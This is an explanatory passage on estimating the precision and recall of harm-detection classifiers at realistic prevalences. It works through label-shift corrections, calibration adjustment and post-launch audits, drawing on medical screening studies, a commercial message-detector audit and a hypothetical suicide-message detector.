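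Weights can also correct the mix within a class if the developers know the mix in deployment. Suppose hard harmless examples make up half the harmless test items but 1% of harmless traffic. Weighting them by 0.02 and the ordinary items by 1.98 gives the false-positive rate for the deployment mix. But weighting adds no information, so if the detector made three mistakes on ordinary messages, the result still depends on those three, however much weight they get.

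#### A check against a complete year of screening

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of correction on breast screening data from three Swedish regions. The full data for 2017 had 867 examinations of women who received a cancer diagnosis within three years and 40,022 of women who did not, a prevalence of 2.1%. The enriched set kept all 867 cancer examinations but only 4,334 of the others, which raised the prevalence to 17%.

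The researchers corrected the enriched set in two ways: copying the healthy examinations until the ratio matched the full year, and drawing weighted random samples. Both methods gave accuracy figures very close to those from the full data. Starting from one healthy examination per cancer instead of five gave similar estimates with wider intervals.

This supports the method, but under favourable conditions. Both sets contained the same cancers, and the healthy examinations in the smaller set were randomly selected from the same screening programme. The comparison also used the decisions of pairs of radiologists rather than the scores of the study's three AI systems. Weighted sampling generally gave wider intervals than copying, which is a reason to prefer it, because copies add no new evidence and counting them as separate examinations makes an interval too narrow.

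The study also shows that a mismatch within the classes can badly distort results. When the researchers applied a threshold chosen on images from GE machines to images from Philips machines, one AI system's false-positive rate was 442% higher than expected, an increase that correcting for the share of cancers would not have revealed.

#### A projection to other patients

Erdoğdu, Gül and colleagues (2026), in *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers*, projected precision for groups they had not tested. They trained models to recognise myeloma, a blood cancer, from routine blood tests. All 422 patients had come to a specialist department with suspected myeloma, and 48.1% had it. The researchers' preferred model had a recall of 88.5% and a false-positive rate of 6.1% on the 127 patients held out for testing.

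| Setting, as the researchers label it | Prevalence | Projected precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the study | 48.1% | 93.1% |
| Enriched referral | 20% | 78.4% |
| Targeted referral | 10% | 61.8% |
| General haematology clinic | 5% | 43.4% |
| General population | 1% | 12.7% |

Even the last row is optimistic, since the paper estimates only 6 or 7 new cases per 100,000 people a year. The projections also have no uncertainty intervals, although the false-positive rate corresponds to only four errors among 66 patients. Precision at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from about 5% to 28% by Ying and colleagues' formula.

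A bigger problem is that the patients without myeloma were ill in other ways. Many had severe anaemia, so higher haemoglobin was associated with myeloma in this group, even though myeloma causes anaemia. Healthy people have higher haemoglobin still, and the model might wrongly treat that as a sign of disease. Erdoğdu and colleagues say the model would need recalibration and separate validation before use in settings with fewer cases. A harm detector tested on messages that users reported would also need both before developers ran it on all messages.

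### Adjusting probability scores

Some detectors give each message a probability of harm. If these probabilities are calibrated on an evenly split test set, half of the messages with a score of 50% are harmful there. In traffic, far fewer would be. Under label shift, each score is as strong evidence of harm as before and only the prior odds change, so the correction adds the same constant to the log odds of every score:

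log odds in traffic = log odds on the test set + ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

From an even split to a prevalence of 0.05%, the constant is −7.6:

| Probability on the evenly split test | Probability in traffic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 0.45% |
| 99% | 4.7% |
| 99.9% | 33.3% |
| 99.99% | 83.3% |

The correction matters for any rule that uses the score's value, although it leaves the messages in the same order. An operator who wants to flag messages that are more likely harmful than not has to set the threshold at 99.95% on the uncorrected scale, which isn't possible if the detector rounds its scores to whole percentages.

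If the corrected probabilities are accurate, their average over the flagged messages is the expected precision, so the operator can estimate precision from unlabelled traffic. The probability at the threshold is lower than the precision because most flagged messages score above the threshold.

Small calibration errors near the top of the scale become large ones after the correction. One of Erdoğdu and colleagues' other models had a calibration slope of 0.60, which means that its predictions were too extreme and their log odds needed multiplying by 0.6. If a harm detector had that slope and no other fault, a message scored at 99% would have a 94% chance of being harmful on the test set and a 0.8% chance in traffic, instead of the 4.7% in the table. Developers therefore have to check calibration at the high scores where the detector will operate, which requires many harmless messages.

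### A commercial detector at three prevalences

Tuzhykov's October 2026 audit is a useful example because it reports precision on nearly balanced test sets and converts it to lower prevalences. It tested Tuteliq Detect, a service platforms can use to screen messages. The detector's maker, Tuteliq AB, engaged ImproveIT Solutions, the software company that commissioned and paid for the study. Tuteliq also provided free access to the detector and its testing tools. According to Tuzhykov, Tuteliq saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors and paid him nothing.

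The vendor's documentation described a different version of the detector and gave no false-positive rate for harmless text. Tuzhykov measured the rate on harmless cases designed to resemble harmful ones. Of the 1,153 harmless cases in all languages, 624 were legitimate messages on the same topic, such as real job offers, and 171 were harmful messages with the harmful elements removed. Another 133 were warnings or educational texts, and 126 were accounts of past incidents.

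A message counted as flagged if the detector recommended some action. The English results were:

| Category | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | Lower bound at 1% prevalence | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
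| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 73.4% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 98.1% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 59.9% |

For social engineering, in which someone manipulates a victim into giving up information or access, precision is 95.7% on the test set, but its lower bound at 1% prevalence is 8.3%. Bayes' formula with the measured rates gives about 18%, so the lower prevalence accounts for the drop from 95.7% to 18%. The remaining drop to 8.3% reflects uncertainty from the small sample. The measured false-positive rate corresponds to five false flags on 117 harmless cases, but the true rate could be as high as 9.6%. Combining that rate with the lower limit of 86.4% for recall gives this bound.

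Three categories had a test precision of 100%, but each had only 115 to 118 harmless cases, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. If the true rate were that high and prevalence were 1%, only about one flag in five would be correct. OpenAI's figure for suicidal messages is 0.05%, one-twentieth of that prevalence. At 0.05%, the measured rates for social engineering would give a precision of about 1%.

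#### What the synthetic cases leave open

Tuzhykov says his precision figures are too low for ordinary traffic, because the harmless test cases were so difficult, and too high for platforms where people mostly discuss money, dating or games. The first claim is plausible. Across all languages, the detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmful messages that had been edited to be harmless, 1.3% of the legitimate messages on the same topic, and none of the other harmless cases. Real traffic probably contains few messages like the edited ones.

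But only 99 cases were unrelated everyday messages. Although none were falsely flagged, the false-flag rate for such messages could still be about 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, precision in ordinary traffic would be lower than the overall English false-flag rate of 1.3% suggests.

The false-positive rate also varied with the source of the text. It was 0.7% on cases from Claude, 2.3% on those from Gemini and 7.7% on those from Qwen, although the Qwen figure comes from only two errors in 26 cases. Tuzhykov had planned a set of cases written by people but ran out of time, so his results can't show how the detector handles human writing. They also can't show how often each kind of harmless message occurs on a real platform. He advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic.

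### Auditing a detector after launch

Once a detector is deployed, its operator can measure precision directly by having people judge a random sample of flagged messages. The share judged harmful is an estimate of precision that requires no assumption about prevalence or label shift.

Recall requires a second random sample, from the messages that the detector did not flag. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out how to combine the two for classifiers at Yahoo Mail, which sort emails into categories such as travel and invoices. Let a be the share of harmful messages in the flagged sample, b the share in the unflagged sample, and f the flag rate:

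recall = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that the detector correctly flags, and the denominator is that share plus the share it misses. Pooling the two samples would give the wrong answer because the operator chose their sizes.

Shang and colleagues wanted to estimate precision and recall to within five percentage points. For one classifier, which flagged about 4.4% of emails with 79% precision and 67% recall, they needed a sample of 307 flagged and 4,410 unflagged emails. For another, which flagged nearly a third of emails, they needed only 447 in total. The unflagged sample has to be large for rare categories because few of the emails in it are misses.

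This becomes impractical when harm is very rare. The example detector misses 50 harmful messages among about 990,000 unflagged ones, or about one in 20,000. By Shang and colleagues' formula, estimating its recall to within five percentage points would require reading about 255,000 unflagged messages and 8,500 flagged ones, which would take some 2,200 hours at half a minute each.

Estimating precision takes much less work. A random sample of 400 flags would contain about 17 harmful messages and put precision between roughly 2.7% and 6.7%. At two minutes per flag, one reviewer could finish in about 13 hours. Shang and colleagues planned to repeat their audits every two weeks or every month, which would be feasible for a sample of this size.

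An operator can estimate an upper limit on recall by sampling unflagged messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful messages the detector missed are among the 1% of unflagged messages with the highest scores. A random sample of 5,000 from that 1% would contain about 20 harmful messages, so the operator would estimate that the whole 1% contains about 40. Since the detector caught 450 and missed at least 40, recall would be at most about 92%. True recall would be lower because the sample excludes the other ten misses, but the operator could still learn from the limit if recall is far lower than the test suggested.

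### When prevalence is unknown or changes

Developers who don't know the deployment prevalence can convert their results using a range of prevalences. This is better than publishing the precision from a balanced test, which assumes a prevalence of 50%, a figure that is wrong for almost any stream of ordinary messages. For the example detector, most flags will be false at any prevalence from 0.01% to 0.2%, so the practical conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the exact figure within that range.

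Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026) handled uncertainty about prevalence by calculating precision twice, once with prevalences from the medical literature and once with the share of patients whose records contained the diagnosis. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* tests MendelScan, a tool that searches patients' records for signs of 34 rare diseases, on 39,655 patients with a diagnosis and two million random controls. Some of the researchers work for Mendelian, the company that makes the tool.

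The median precision across the tool's 42 algorithms was 3.1% with the first source and 2.5% with the second, but individual diseases could differ far more. For Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, precision was 42.0% (interval 35% to 49%) with the published prevalence and 10.7% (8% to 14%) with the recorded one. The odds corresponding to these precisions differ by a factor of six, so the two prevalences must differ by about as much. Neither interval comes close to including the other estimate, because both cover only sampling error and treat the prevalence as exact.

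After launch, operators can estimate the prevalence themselves. It is tempting to start from the flag rate and subtract the expected false positives:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the example detector's exact rates, this gives an estimate of 0.05%. But the false-positive rate is known from the test only to be between 0.5% and 1.8%, and over that range the estimate falls from about 0.6% to −0.9%. The method fails because it subtracts false flags from total flags, and the true flags that remain are a tiny fraction of either number.

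Auditing a sample of flags gives a better estimate of prevalence. If the detector flags 1.04% of traffic and 4.3% of those flags are correct, then correct flags make up 0.045% of traffic, so at least that much is harmful. Dividing by a recall of 90% gives an estimated prevalence of 0.05%. With a sample of 400 flags, the estimate would lie between about 0.03% and 0.08%. The estimate also depends on the recall measured on the test set. If the detector catches only half of the harmful messages in deployment, the prevalence is nearly twice as high.

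Changing prevalence is a reason to date the estimate, repeat the audit, and publish the error rates. An operator can then use the error rates to recalculate precision for a new prevalence without a new test. But a sudden change in prevalence may come with a new kind of harmful message, and the old recall may then no longer hold.

### Reporting the results

Medical researchers have made these conversions fairly routine. Ying and colleagues advise against calculating precision directly from studies with extra cases. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues say that precision has to be adjusted in a study like theirs, and they also report recall, specificity, likelihood ratios and expected flags per 100,000 patients. Erdoğdu and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models that use machine learning. Their paper describes how patients entered the study, gives intervals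 for the error rates and assesses calibration. But it gives no intervals for the projected precision, which shows that following a guideline doesn't guarantee a complete report.

Reporting on harm detectors varies. Tuzhykov reported both error rates, as did Kramár and colleagues, but *Baszta* ranks detectors by recall and F1. Anthropic published a flag rate for real traffic, and OpenAI gave no error rates for the system behind its estimates of sensitive conversations. These examples are too few to establish what is typical, but they show that a reader often has to work out the expected precision or do without it.

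The definition of a harmful case is easy to leave out, but measured recall depends on it. In the Swedish screening data, radiologists' recall for the same kind of readings was 93% when only cancers found within 12 months counted, and 54% when the period was 36 months.

The other is the exact version of the detector. During Tuzhykov's study, Tuteliq released new versions almost daily. A further run used the next day's release and also gave the detector information about where most of the conversations had taken place. Recall over all languages rose from 90.5% to 94.3%, but the share of harmless cases flagged also rose, from 1.6% to 2.4%. At a prevalence of 1%, these changes would lower precision from about 36% to 28%.

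#### A completed report for the example detector

The error rates below are those of the hypothetical detector used throughout, and its test set details are invented to match them. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 1.0, one fixed threshold |
| Unit | Single messages |
| Definition of harmful | Possible suicidal planning, ideation or intent, explicit or implicit |
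| Harmful test items | 1,000, from user reports and earlier random samples, none chosen by this detector |
| Harmless test items | 1,000, drawn at random from traffic, one per user |
| Test prevalence | 50% |
| Counts | 900 true positives, 100 false negatives, 10 false positives, 990 true negatives |
| Recall | 90.0% (88.0% to 91.7%) |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 (49 to 167) |
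| Precision on the test set | 98.9%, valid only at 50% prevalence |
| Expected prevalence | 0.05%, plausible range 0.01% to 0.2%, based on OpenAI's estimate of October 2025 |
| Expected precision at 0.05% | 4.3% (2.4% to 7.7%) |
| Expected precision at 0.01% | 0.9% (0.5% to 1.6%) |
| Expected precision at 0.2% | 15.3% (8.9% to 25.1%) |
| Prevalence at which half of flags are right | 1.1% (0.6% to 2.0%) |
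| Expected flags per million messages at 0.05% | 450 true and 9,995 false (false flags: 5,400 to 18,300) |
| Review time per million messages | 348 hours at two minutes per flag |
| Known gaps | User reports may contain too few indirect messages, so recall may be too high |
| Intended use | Human review or a helpline banner, with no automatic refusal or suspension |
| Audit after launch | 400 random flags a month for precision; recall in traffic not measured |

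Readers who disagree with the assumed prevalence can use the counts to redo the calculation. Developers can use them to decide which messages to label next. Here, all the expected precisions depend on only ten false positives, so labeling more harmless messages would make the estimates more precise. If the developers tested 10,000 harmless messages instead of 1,000 and the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, the interval for precision at 0.05% prevalence would narrow to between 3.6% and 5.2%.
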